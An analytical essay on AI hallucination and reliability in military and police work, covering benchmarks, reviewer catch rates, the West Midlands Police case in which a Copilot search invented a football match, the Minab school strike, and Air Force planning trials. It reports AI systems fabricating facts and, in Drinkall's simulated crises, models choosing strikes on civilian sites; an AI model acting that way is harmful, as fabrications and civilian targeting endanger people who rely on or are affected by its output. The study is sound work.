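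Argon's 4% also needs careful interpretation. The model is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It gives at most about 4 wrong answers in 100, which is excellent, but this is partly because it leaves many questions without a full answer.

A common worry about such tests is that developers may have trained their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that this happened.

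By April, Artificial Analysis had made this benchmark, which penalizes wrong answers, one of ten tests in its general index of model quality, close to what Kalai and colleagues had recommended. If their argument about incentives is right, such a change should lower hallucination rates, and rates did fall. But developers changed many other things about their models in the same months, and nobody has separated the effects.

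### Supplied documents and long research tasks

A model that rarely makes errors when recalling facts may still summarise a document incorrectly. Researchers distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the material the user supplied. In the bridge example, the invented engineer survey was extrinsic and the misread weight limit was intrinsic. Recall tests such as AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA detect only extrinsic hallucinations, but much of the work on GenAI.mil, such as drafting a report from source papers, depends on avoiding intrinsic ones.

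Other tests come closer to this work. Artificial Analysis runs one that requires models to find and combine information from documents of up to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. It also runs a legal test of 120 private tasks, developed with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. Three judges mark each piece of work, and the test also checks the work against the source documents for hallucinations. A memo that meets every other requirement but contains a serious hallucination gets no credit. That rule is sensible for staff work too, but the score is not a hallucination rate, because a low score may reflect poor legal analysis as well as invented facts.

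The error rate for long research reports also depends on whether one counts false claims or reports that contain them. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a report with 20 claims has about a 33% chance of containing at least one false statement. A developer could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate per claim, even though a critic could point out that a third of the reports contain an error. Kalai and colleagues count any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, but add that for long answers it would be natural to measure the degree of hallucination. In practice, the claims are also not independent, because an early mistake about what a ship is carrying can lead to errors in every later sentence about where the cargo is going and why.

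Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. If a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for admitting this, a guess is still the best way to score.

### Secret, new and contradictory material

There are good theoretical reasons to expect models to make more false statements about military matters. A commercial model's training text should not contain secret facts, and it cannot include where a unit moved last night. Without access to other sources, the model can produce a well-formed answer about such things but has no way to distinguish the true answer from false ones, just as with an unknown birthday. Military questions may also differ in style and vocabulary from most of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues list such differences among the causes of error.

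But secrecy does not have to lead to hallucination. A model that abstains well could answer that it has no information about an unfamiliar unit. An analyst can also give a model on a classified network the secret documents it needs. The chatbot in the ship case apparently had intercepts, so it probably failed to use them correctly.

Contradictory material creates another problem. If one survey gives the bridge a limit of 40 tonnes and another gives 30, the best answer reports both and explains which is newer. A test that accepts only one answer may mark that reply wrong. The theory does not handle it well either, because it sorts answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know". It also does not account for information missing from the question, such as the fact that the officer is asking about tracked vehicles.

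The benchmarks above do not test these predictions. AA-Omniscience has no military section, and SimpleQA covers general knowledge. Johansson and Riihonen's trial of Copilot on three texts was far too small to give an error rate. A commander therefore cannot apply a public leaderboard figure, whether 4% or 88%, to conflicting field reports.

The Pentagon is in a much better position to measure this, because it has the users, the documents and the results of their work. But as of June 2026, it had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessments of GenAI.mil's output, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The article may be wrong about some details, since it listed ChatGPT and Grok on the platform months before Vincent reported their arrival. Officials do quote time savings, but those don't measure how often the output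 is wrong.

The Next Web considered the risk of such paperwork relatively low because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. That may be true, but confirming it requires knowing how many errors the drafts contain and how many of them reviewers catch.

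## How does a false output become a military danger?

A false statement from a model does harm only when somebody acts on it. How many get that far depends on how much people use the model, how often it is wrong, and how many of its errors slip past the people who handle its output:

errors acted on = outputs × error rate × share missed by the user × share missed by each later reviewer

The catch rate is the share of a model's errors that a person or a check detects before anyone acts on them. The missed share is the rest, so a user with a catch rate of 70% misses 30%.

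Some invented numbers show how the terms combine. A headquarters staff gets 10,000 outputs from a model, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. The users catch 70% of these errors and pass on the other 60. A reviewer catches half of those, so 30 errors reach a decision. Now suppose the staff also have the model turn their notes into polished reports, which look so official that the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors. Then 54 errors reach a decision, although the model is just as accurate and its users are just as careful.

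| Change from the starting case | Wrong outputs | Left after the user | Left after the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Reviewer catches 10%, not 50% | 200 | 60 | 54 |
| Staff get 20,000 outputs, not 10,000 | 400 | 120 | 60 |
| Model is wrong 1% of the time, not 2% | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| User catches 85%, not 70% | 200 | 30 | 15 |

Because the terms multiply, training that raised the users' catch rate from 70% to 85% would reduce the remaining errors as much as halving the model's error rate. But a change elsewhere in the chain can cancel most of the gain. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors that the trained users miss, 27 errors remain, almost as many as before the training.

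A reviewer's catch rate matters only for the errors the user has missed, which tend to be harder to find. If 140 of the 200 errors are misquoted figures, which anyone can find by opening the source, and 60 are unsupported inferences, the user may find all the misquoted figures and none of the inferences. A reviewer who checks the same way will also miss all 60 inferences. Someone who assumed that the reviewer would catch 70% of the remaining errors, as the user did of the original 200, would have expected only 18 to get through.

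The formula also leaves out the correct outputs that people reject. A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every output, but the model would then be useless.

### More drafts, less time

An official estimates that about half a million people in the Pentagon use generative AI nearly every day. If each of them relied on one output a day, the invented rates above would give 10,000 wrong outputs daily. Users would miss 3,000 of them, and reviewers would miss 1,500 of those. Most of the errors would be trivial, but many everyday outputs never go to a reviewer, so the user is the last person to check them.

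The volume and the stakes will probably grow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, according to Edwards (2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The department is also testing agents on part of the paperwork required before software may run on military networks. If an agent's output goes into the next step without anyone reading it, users will catch none of its errors at that step.

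Reviewers also catch a smaller share of errors as volume rises, because they do not get more hours when their colleagues draft faster. A reviewer with eight hours and 40 reports has 12 minutes for each, which may be enough to open the most important source. With 160 reports, the reviewer has three minutes for each, which is enough to read the text but not to check it. Doubling the number of outputs can therefore more than double the number of errors that people act on.

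In combat, there may be even less time to check an output. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval is a useful check only if the person giving it has time to find a reason to refuse.

### Polish, lost sources and repetition

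In the ship episode, a second use of AI made the false cargo claim look like an ordinary intelligence report. Business Today, retelling CNN's story, wrote that commanders trusted it because of its official formatting. That is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and the fall to 10% in the example above is only an assumption, but the mechanism is plausible. Before language models, a well-organised report with the right headings showed that somebody had spent hours on it and had probably read the sources, whereas a model can produce the same headings in seconds whether or not anyone has read them.

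Copying a model's answer into a report can also hide the fact that a model wrote it. If a reviewer knew that five of a report's hundred sentences came from a model, they could check the sources for those five. Otherwise, they would have to check all hundred or pick some at random.

When several reports repeat the same false output, they can seem to confirm each other. Suppose each of three reports has a 10% chance of being wrong about a bridge. The chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000 if their writers worked independently, but 1 in 10 if they all copied the same chatbot answer. A commander who doesn't know that the reports share a source may underestimate the chance that all three are wrong by a factor of 100.

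Grounding a model in retrieved documents can make this worse. Suppose the supply officer in the bridge example files a route report with the model's invented limit of 60 tonnes. A colleague who looks for support a week later will find that report, and so will a model that retrieves documents from the same files. The model will repeat the number and cite a real document, and the fabrication will have become ordinary bad source data.

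### Searching for something rare

Even a very accurate tool gives mostly false alarms if what it is meant to detect is rare enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one cargo in 5,000 is illicit, and a tool flags 95% of the illicit cargoes and only 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Under 4% of its alarms are right, though most people would expect an alarm from such a tool to be right.

Counting a million cargoes shows why. Only 200 of them are illicit, and the tool flags 190 of these. The other 999,800 are legitimate, and the tool wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 4,999. That makes 5,189 alarms, of which 190 are true:

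share of alarms that are true = 190 / (190 + 4,999) ≈ 3.7%

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the tool sorts 99.5% of cargoes correctly. But a tool that never raised an alarm would sort 99.98% correctly, because nearly all cargoes are legitimate.

A language model is a tool of this kind when staff use it to search manifests for items that could belong to a weapons programme. The arithmetic is the same whatever kind of error causes a false alarm, and it is a reason to doubt an alarming answer even from a model that rarely makes mistakes.

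How much an analyst should doubt an alarm depends on what they knew before running the tool. If informants have already narrowed the search to a group of ships in which one cargo in 50 is illicit, about 80% of the same tool's alarms will be true. An analyst should treat an alarm as a reason to look further when running the tool on every ship in the Gulf, but can give it more weight when checking a few ships already under suspicion, as long as the suspicion didn't come from the same tool.

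Even a very accurate reviewer would leave many mistakes. Suppose a reviewer clears 95% of the false alarms and never clears a true one, far better than the reviewer in the first example. About 250 legitimate ships would stay on the list with the 190 illicit ones, so more than half of the boardings would be mistakes. The reviewer would also have to check about 26 false alarms for each true one, and might start dismissing every alarm after a few days.

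A second check that was as accurate as the tool, and independent of it, would raise the share of true alarms to about 88%. The port that loaded the ship might provide such a check. Another model reading the same summary of the manifest would not be independent, because an error in the summary would affect both models.

### Reports to Congress

The damage from an undetected error depends on what people do with it, how fast they act, and whether they can reverse what they did. Reports to Congress are among the Pentagon's safer tasks on all three counts. The department sent Congress about 500 in 2000 and 1,400 a year by 2020, according to 24tv.ua's *Пентагон требует от своих сотрудников использовать ИИ для подготовки 1400 отчетов*, a Russian-language retelling of a TechRadar article. The reports are often formulaic, and few people read them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer,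 urged staff to use AI for this work, and *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can* (Hale, 2026) quotes him in its headline.

Suppose such a report gives a false figure for how many aircraft are fit to fly. Nobody would fire a missile because of it, and the department can send a correction if a congressional aide queries the number. Congress could still fund the wrong repair programme, and the next year's report might copy the figure. The report's small readership limits the damage but also makes it less likely that someone will notice the mistake.

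If the staff spent 20 of the 195 hours saved in Michael's example checking every figure against its source, they would still finish far sooner than before. No case of hallucination in these reports is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that the reports are accurate, because the Pentagon has not published error rates for its drafts.

### The football match that never took place

In a British police case, a false output passed through several layers of an organisation. The case is civilian, but it resembles military intelligence work in that one group writes a threat assessment and another uses it to decide what to do.

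Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, relying on an assessment by West Midlands Police, advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their information in writing for a new meeting on 24 October. The police report described Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham on 9 November 2023, which never took place.

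Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, looked into the assessment for the government. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reports that a member of the force told his inspectors the match had come from a search with Microsoft's Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination". Anyone checking a list of West Ham's fixtures would have found the error within a minute.

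The chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The most senior level of the force approved the report, which was a review of sorts, but some of its contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence took no part in preparing it. The reviewer most likely to catch the error never saw it, so that reviewer's catch rate in the formula was zero.

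The force then had trouble establishing where the claim came from. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported that he later admitted in a letter to MPs that Copilot had been used. His denials may have been sincere, because a sentence in a finished report doesn't show which tool produced it.

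Computing said in its headline that the AI error was "behind" the decision to ban the fans. That is doubtful for the West Ham match, because it appeared in writing eight days after the group had given its advice. Cooke supposed that the commanders already had the later report's errors in mind when they recommended the ban, but he did not date the Copilot search. The group certainly had the false match in front of it on 24 October, when its chair intended to reconsider the whole question.

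Copilot may have had more influence through other claims. The force originally planned for the visiting fans to attend, but changed its mind because of its view of the disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers repeated the inaccurate information to the advisory group and to Parliament. Anyone who heard the same account from several officers could easily have taken the repetition for confirmation. The MPs concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

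Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only one, the football match, to AI. Among the other errors, the report claimed that 5,000 officers had policed the match in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 as the number in Paris for a different match. The report also said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi supporter who had been thrown into a canal. The force had official Dutch reports that gave the correct version.

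Most of these errors made the visiting fans look more dangerous, and Cooke found that confirmation bias had influenced the assessment. People are less likely to check a statement that supports what they already think, whether it comes from a model or a colleague. A lesson on hallucination might have led somebody to look up the West Ham match, but it would have done less to prevent the error about the canal, where the right answer was in the force's own documents.

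The police kept poor records of their human sources too. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police wrote an email from his handwritten notes and then threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the call, so the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said. The errors about Amsterdam became public in late November, after the match, when The Sunday Times obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it.

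The consequences were serious for a football match. Fans lost the chance to attend, and the force damaged its relations with local Jews. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) said on 26 August that Guildford, by then the former chief constable, was under investigation for his conduct, along with three officers and a staff member. It had not announced any findings.

### The school in Minab

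A missile strike is at the other extreme, because nobody can undo it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Accounts based on the Pentagon's investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more.

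The evidence in the Minab case, which people often mention in discussions of military AI, points to an old database entry rather than a hallucination. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By about 2017 walls separated it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. This entry is like the surveyor's typing error in the bridge example, because software that reported it faithfully would have reported something false.

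According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an American analyst noticed the change and noted it in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated its database entry.

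The formula can be far off when reviewers share a source, as in those reviews. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all three would miss it one time in eight. But if they all rely on the same old entry and never see the remark in the other tool, a fourth or fifth review barely raises the chance of catching the error. The New York Times found that targeting officials also used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

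Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise the target list, and they pointed to earlier cuts in the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Together, these changes amount to removing a reviewer from the formula while increasing the volume.

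AI did play a part, though probably not by inventing anything. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies. These tools could help, but only if they have access to where somebody recorded the correction.

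All of this comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released the report its investigators submitted in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials planned in October to withhold it until after the November elections, and a spokesman said the inquiry was still going on. ABC Color reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions and that the United States had not acknowledged responsibility. By then, a UN fact-finding mission had found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to believe that it was a war crime.

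If the officials' account is right, teaching staff about hallucination would not have saved the school. A well-trained user who compared Maven's output with the target database would have found that they matched. Teaching staff about Maven itself might have helped more, because those who knew that it did not reliably check the age of its data could have asked for a recent satellite image. They would still have needed time to look at the image, and the military would still have needed to connect the analyst's remark to the database.

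## What does it mean to know a model's strengths and unsuitable uses?

People who advise users to learn a model's strengths and weaknesses may want them to know that models make mistakes, which kinds of task a model does badly, or whether a particular answer is wrong. The analyst in the ship episode had probably heard that chatbots make mistakes, and may have known that they are weak at identifying industrial goods. But the analyst could not have determined from either fact whether this ship carried nuclear components.

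### What 20 checks can find

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and that checking an answer always exposes any error in it. One user knows only that models err, and checks 50 answers at random. On average, this user catches 5 errors and needlessly checks 45 right answers. A second user knows where this model tends to err, and checks 20 answers, of which 8 are wrong. The first user would have to check 80 answers to catch 8 errors on average.

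The second user is better at discrimination, the ability to tell a model's wrong outputs from its right ones. Being more suspicious of every answer doesn't replace that ability. If a stern warning leads the first user to check 80 answers instead of 50, the extra 30 checks find only 3 more errors, because the user is still choosing at random.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A user who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones can only reduce one kind of mistake by making more of the other. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a pilot in trials of AI assistants in fighter jets who was so sure the tool would endanger him that he switched it off before it could help.

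Knowing which tasks a model does badly is more useful than knowing only that it makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives 50 answers about well-known tanks, with 1 error, and 50 about minor bridges, with 9. A user who knows that the model does badly on bridges can catch 9 of the 10 errors by checking only those 50 answers. But if the user has time for only 20 checks, they have to pick 20 of the bridge answers at random.

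| What the user knows | Errors caught with 20 checks, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Models make mistakes | 2 |
| This model does badly on minor bridges | 3.6 |
| Which answers look wrong, as the second user does | 8 |

Discrimination therefore matters most when time is short. It also bears most directly on an officer's decision about whether to send a convoy over one particular bridge.

### How well people tell right from wrong

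Real users do much worse than the second user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to academic and trivia questions, along with the models' usual explanations. Each person estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right.

The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Participants averaged between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

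The same measure can be applied to the 100 answers above. For somebody who sorts answers into doubted and trusted, it works out as

score = (1 + share of wrong answers doubted − share of right answers doubted) / 2

The second user doubts 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 12 of the 90 right ones, which gives a score of (1 + 0.80 − 0.13) / 2, or about 0.83. Somebody with a score of 0.6 who also doubted 20 answers would catch about 4 errors instead of 8. The conversion is rough because the participants gave percentages and did not sort answers into two piles, but it shows that people's ordinary ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is well below what the example assumes.

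In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on that measure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's level of confidence, and the researchers found no good evidence of a real difference. A commander who asks a model to justify its answer at length may therefore trust it more for no good reason.

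People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers to the academic questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. An analyst who doubts a claim about a ship's cargo still has to find out what the cargo is.

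Most participants were not experts in the subjects they were asked about. With the model's help they got about half of the academic questions right, almost exactly as many as the model did alone. A military engineer would surely judge an answer about bridges better than the participants judged answers about physics. But staff often turn to a model because they don't know the subject, which puts them in much the same position as the participants.

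### The wrong lessons from right answers

If people can't judge single answers well, they might still learn from experience which tasks to avoid. This is hard because models' abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. For example, people naturally assume that a model that can solve equations can also add, because this is nearly always true of a person.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collects cases where this assumption fails. The model Llama-2 70B correctly solved an economics problem about income and saving but got a basic arithmetic sum wrong. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed at an almost identical puzzle. People who saw the first answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the second one right.

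The researchers surveyed people about 79 kinds of task. A participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers used nearly 19,000 such examples to train a program to predict people's beliefs, then compared its predictions with the actual results of eight models.

The ranking of the models depended on how much confidence a user required before relying on one. For a user who required 50%, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. That gap is small, and GPT-4 still led at 90%, so the experiment is modest evidence that more capable models mislead people more when stakes are high.

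In an example from the same paper, two imaginary models can both do all arithmetic. The better one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the better model do multivariable calculus, trusts it with all mathematics, and gets a wrong answer to every question on single-variable calculus. The user therefore gets more wrong answers from the more capable model.

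Vafa and colleagues tested models that are now old, and their participants saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Someone who uses a model every day for the same job will learn much more. But users learn only from the errors they notice. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong and a user spots 4, the user counts the other 6 as correct and may conclude, after months of use, that the model is wrong 4% of the time.

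### When the model changes

Knowing one model can also mislead a user about the next. In the October 2026 recall test, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, so the two need different amounts of checking. A sergeant who spent the spring learning where Gemini fails may be using ChatGPT, Grok or a new version of Gemini on GenAI.mil by the autumn.

Models also differ in the choices they make. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each of three models. In each crisis, one model played all six invented countries, choosing from a menu of 30 actions over 14 turns. The actions ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military sites, dual-use sites such as bridges and ports, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. The simulations did not test hallucination, because the models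 chose actions rather than reported facts.

| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per crisis | Dual-use strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall's experiment shows that the choice of model mattered more than the region (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East), which was the only other thing it varied. This doesn't establish Drinkall's broader conclusion that the choice of model is "the primary predictor" of moral and legal risk in targeting. The instructions and the menu of 30 actions stayed the same throughout, and either might matter more than the model or the region. Half of the actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression.

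The differences between models also depend on the measure. The models did not differ reliably in strikes on dual-use sites, and in the number of civilian strikes, only the gap between Llama and Gemini was too large to attribute to chance. No human officers played the same crises, so nobody can tell whether officers would have hit fewer hospitals.

Drinkall used data from past conflicts to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. An officer who tested a model with one or two questions and found its suggestions restrained could have formed too good an opinion of it.

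### The Air Force's planning trials

Even specialists with time and a scoring system find it hard to tell how good a tool is. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI that writes courses of action, as part of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. After the first trial, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Officials gave differing accounts of the second.

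In that trial, DASH-2, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match a weapon and an aircraft to a target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced 10 in about eight seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team in charge, told reporters that September that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes one example, in which a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

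The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more positive. It reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true. If the human teams' plans often failed too, a tool could match them and still produce many bad plans. The official account includes no figure for the human teams, so readers can't tell whether this happened. The same error rate is also a bigger problem when a tool produces more plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid (a rate that may belong to a different tool), a commander would face about 90 bad options mixed in with 210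 good ones for each problem.

The third trial, DASH-3, held in September 2025, produced the most striking results. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said in Henley's Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

Ohlund himself gave reasons not to take the comparison at face value, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants tasks outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents,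 while the company behind the best tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so that its software could use them. The comparison also sets the 97% for the best of several tools against the 48% for the human participants as a group. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

His team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3, which is encouraging, but a plan can fail without containing an invented fact. For example, choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day is an oversight, although The War Zone's headline about DASH-2 called such errors hallucinations. DASH-3 was a poor test of whether the tools had stopped making this kind of error, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves.

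The human score of 48% also casts doubt on whether staff can check a tool's output. Participants who didn't know enough about electronic warfare to plan with it may also have missed a tool's mistakes about it, although recognising a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. Such a plan is a good first draft for someone who can tell which parts need fixing.

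Officials have said more about speed than about quality after later trials. Ohlund reported much faster decisions after a larger experiment in May 2026, while the data were still being analyzed, according to Host (2026) in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*. In Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, officials stressed lower mental workload and easier cooperation between the Air Force and the Space Force.

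### Which tasks can staff check?

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, said at the conference where General Claude spoke that he wanted to keep AI to narrow uses in which operators still have a good sense of what the result should look like. This avoids some of the difficulty of knowing a model, because it relies on operators' knowledge of their own work, which changes more slowly than the models do.

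*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 position paper by Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University in Virginia, offers another way to sort uses. Its chart places them by how likely a failure is to kill or injure people and by how much a system's output varies when the input stays the same. For staff work, ease of checking is a more useful second axis, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is no safer for being consistent. The table below sorts tasks from earlier in this account, and a few others, by likelihood of harm and ease of checking. The placings are judgements, since nobody has published data on the consequences of errors in these tasks.

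| Task | How somebody can check the answer | What an undetected error could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job description | The manager reads it and knows the job | A confused applicant |
| Summarising a supplied regulation | Open the regulation at the right line | A wrong decision, usually reversible |
| Drafting a report to Congress | Compare every figure with its source, which takes hours | Misspent money or a correction |
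| Stating a bridge's load limit from memory | Find a real survey, if one exists | A vehicle in the river and deaths |
| Translating an intercepted message | Ask a linguist with the right clearance | A false warning or a missed one |
| Writing a course of action | Ask specialists in each weapon and domain, given time | A failed mission and deaths |
| Inferring what a cargo is for | Seek independent evidence about the buyer | An armed boarding on false grounds |
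| Choosing and striking a target without human approval | Nobody can check before the strike | Deaths that nobody can reverse |

A general-purpose model is well suited to the tasks in the upper rows, which include most of the known work on GenAI.mil. For tasks in the lower rows, the case for using one depends on whether someone will actually do the check.

A task can also move down the table after the model has answered, as the question about the ship's cargo did when planners began to rely on the answer. So labelling a task at the start gives little protection unless somebody checks the answer again when its use changes.

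### Should some uses be off limits?

Cummings would exclude everything at the bottom of the table. She proposes that governments and other organisations prohibit generative AI from controlling, directing, guiding or governing any weapon, whether on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers have reliable models of when hallucinations are likely and developers have a proper science of testing, with physical ranges where they can expose systems to realistic conditions without endangering the public.

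She observes that drones are good at keeping themselves stable and following rules, but people still supervise them because situations arise that no rule covers. She cites a factory that the United States bombed in Iraq in 1991. It had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory, US officials called it a biological weapons plant, and people still dispute which it was. She argues that using a model that sometimes makes things up in such a decision adds uncertainty where there is already too much.

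She also doubts that human supervision would make such a weapon safe, because a stream of false information under time pressure overloads operators, who then tend to follow the machine. She draws a comparison with self-driving cars. By her account, false detections, in which a car brakes for an object that is not there, have caused about twice as many crashes as missed objects, and the cars still need people watching them remotely. The comparison is suggestive, but those errors come from systems that interpret camera and sensor data, not from language models.

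Some of Cummings's evidence is out of date. She cites research in which GPT-4 produced a successful plan in about 12% of attempts, and current models are far more capable. A more lasting objection to the conditions for lifting the ban is that armed forces use missiles and people without being able to predict each failure, and a commander might reasonably accept a weapon whose measured failure rate is low enough. Cummings could answer that a failure rate holds only in conditions like those of the test, and that an enemy will try to create different ones.

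She herself considers another objection, that engineers discover some faults only through real use. Nobody knew how common false braking was until the cars were on the road. Her test ranges are meant to answer this objection, though no range can reproduce a war. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Ryan Tseng of Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft, suggested a compromise in which engineers keep language models separate from flight controls and other critical systems. That would prevent a hallucination from crashing the aircraft, but a hallucination could still send it to the wrong target.

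The scope of the ban is also unclear for the cases most relevant here. The chatbot in the ship episode did not control a weapon, but Cummings's wording covers any influence on how people direct a weapon, and any system that could indirectly cause death. That might include an intelligence summary, in which case the proposal would exclude much more than autonomous weapons. She lists translation among the benign uses of generative AI, but a mistranslated intercept could get people killed.

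Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that having a person approve every recommendation is not always a meaningful safeguard. When a model draws on thousands of pieces of data, nobody can check them all to find out whether its conclusion is wrong. The approver knows that the model can err but has no good way to tell whether it has.

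However, reviewers can sometimes test the model's conclusion against independent evidence instead of retracing its work. One recent satellite image could have corrected the database entry for the school in Minab, regardless of how many records the target list drew on. Officials in the ship case refuted the chatbot's claim once they looked into it. Khlaaf's objection is strongest where no independent evidence exists, as when judging what an enemy intends, or where there is no time to get it, as when a target appears for a few seconds.

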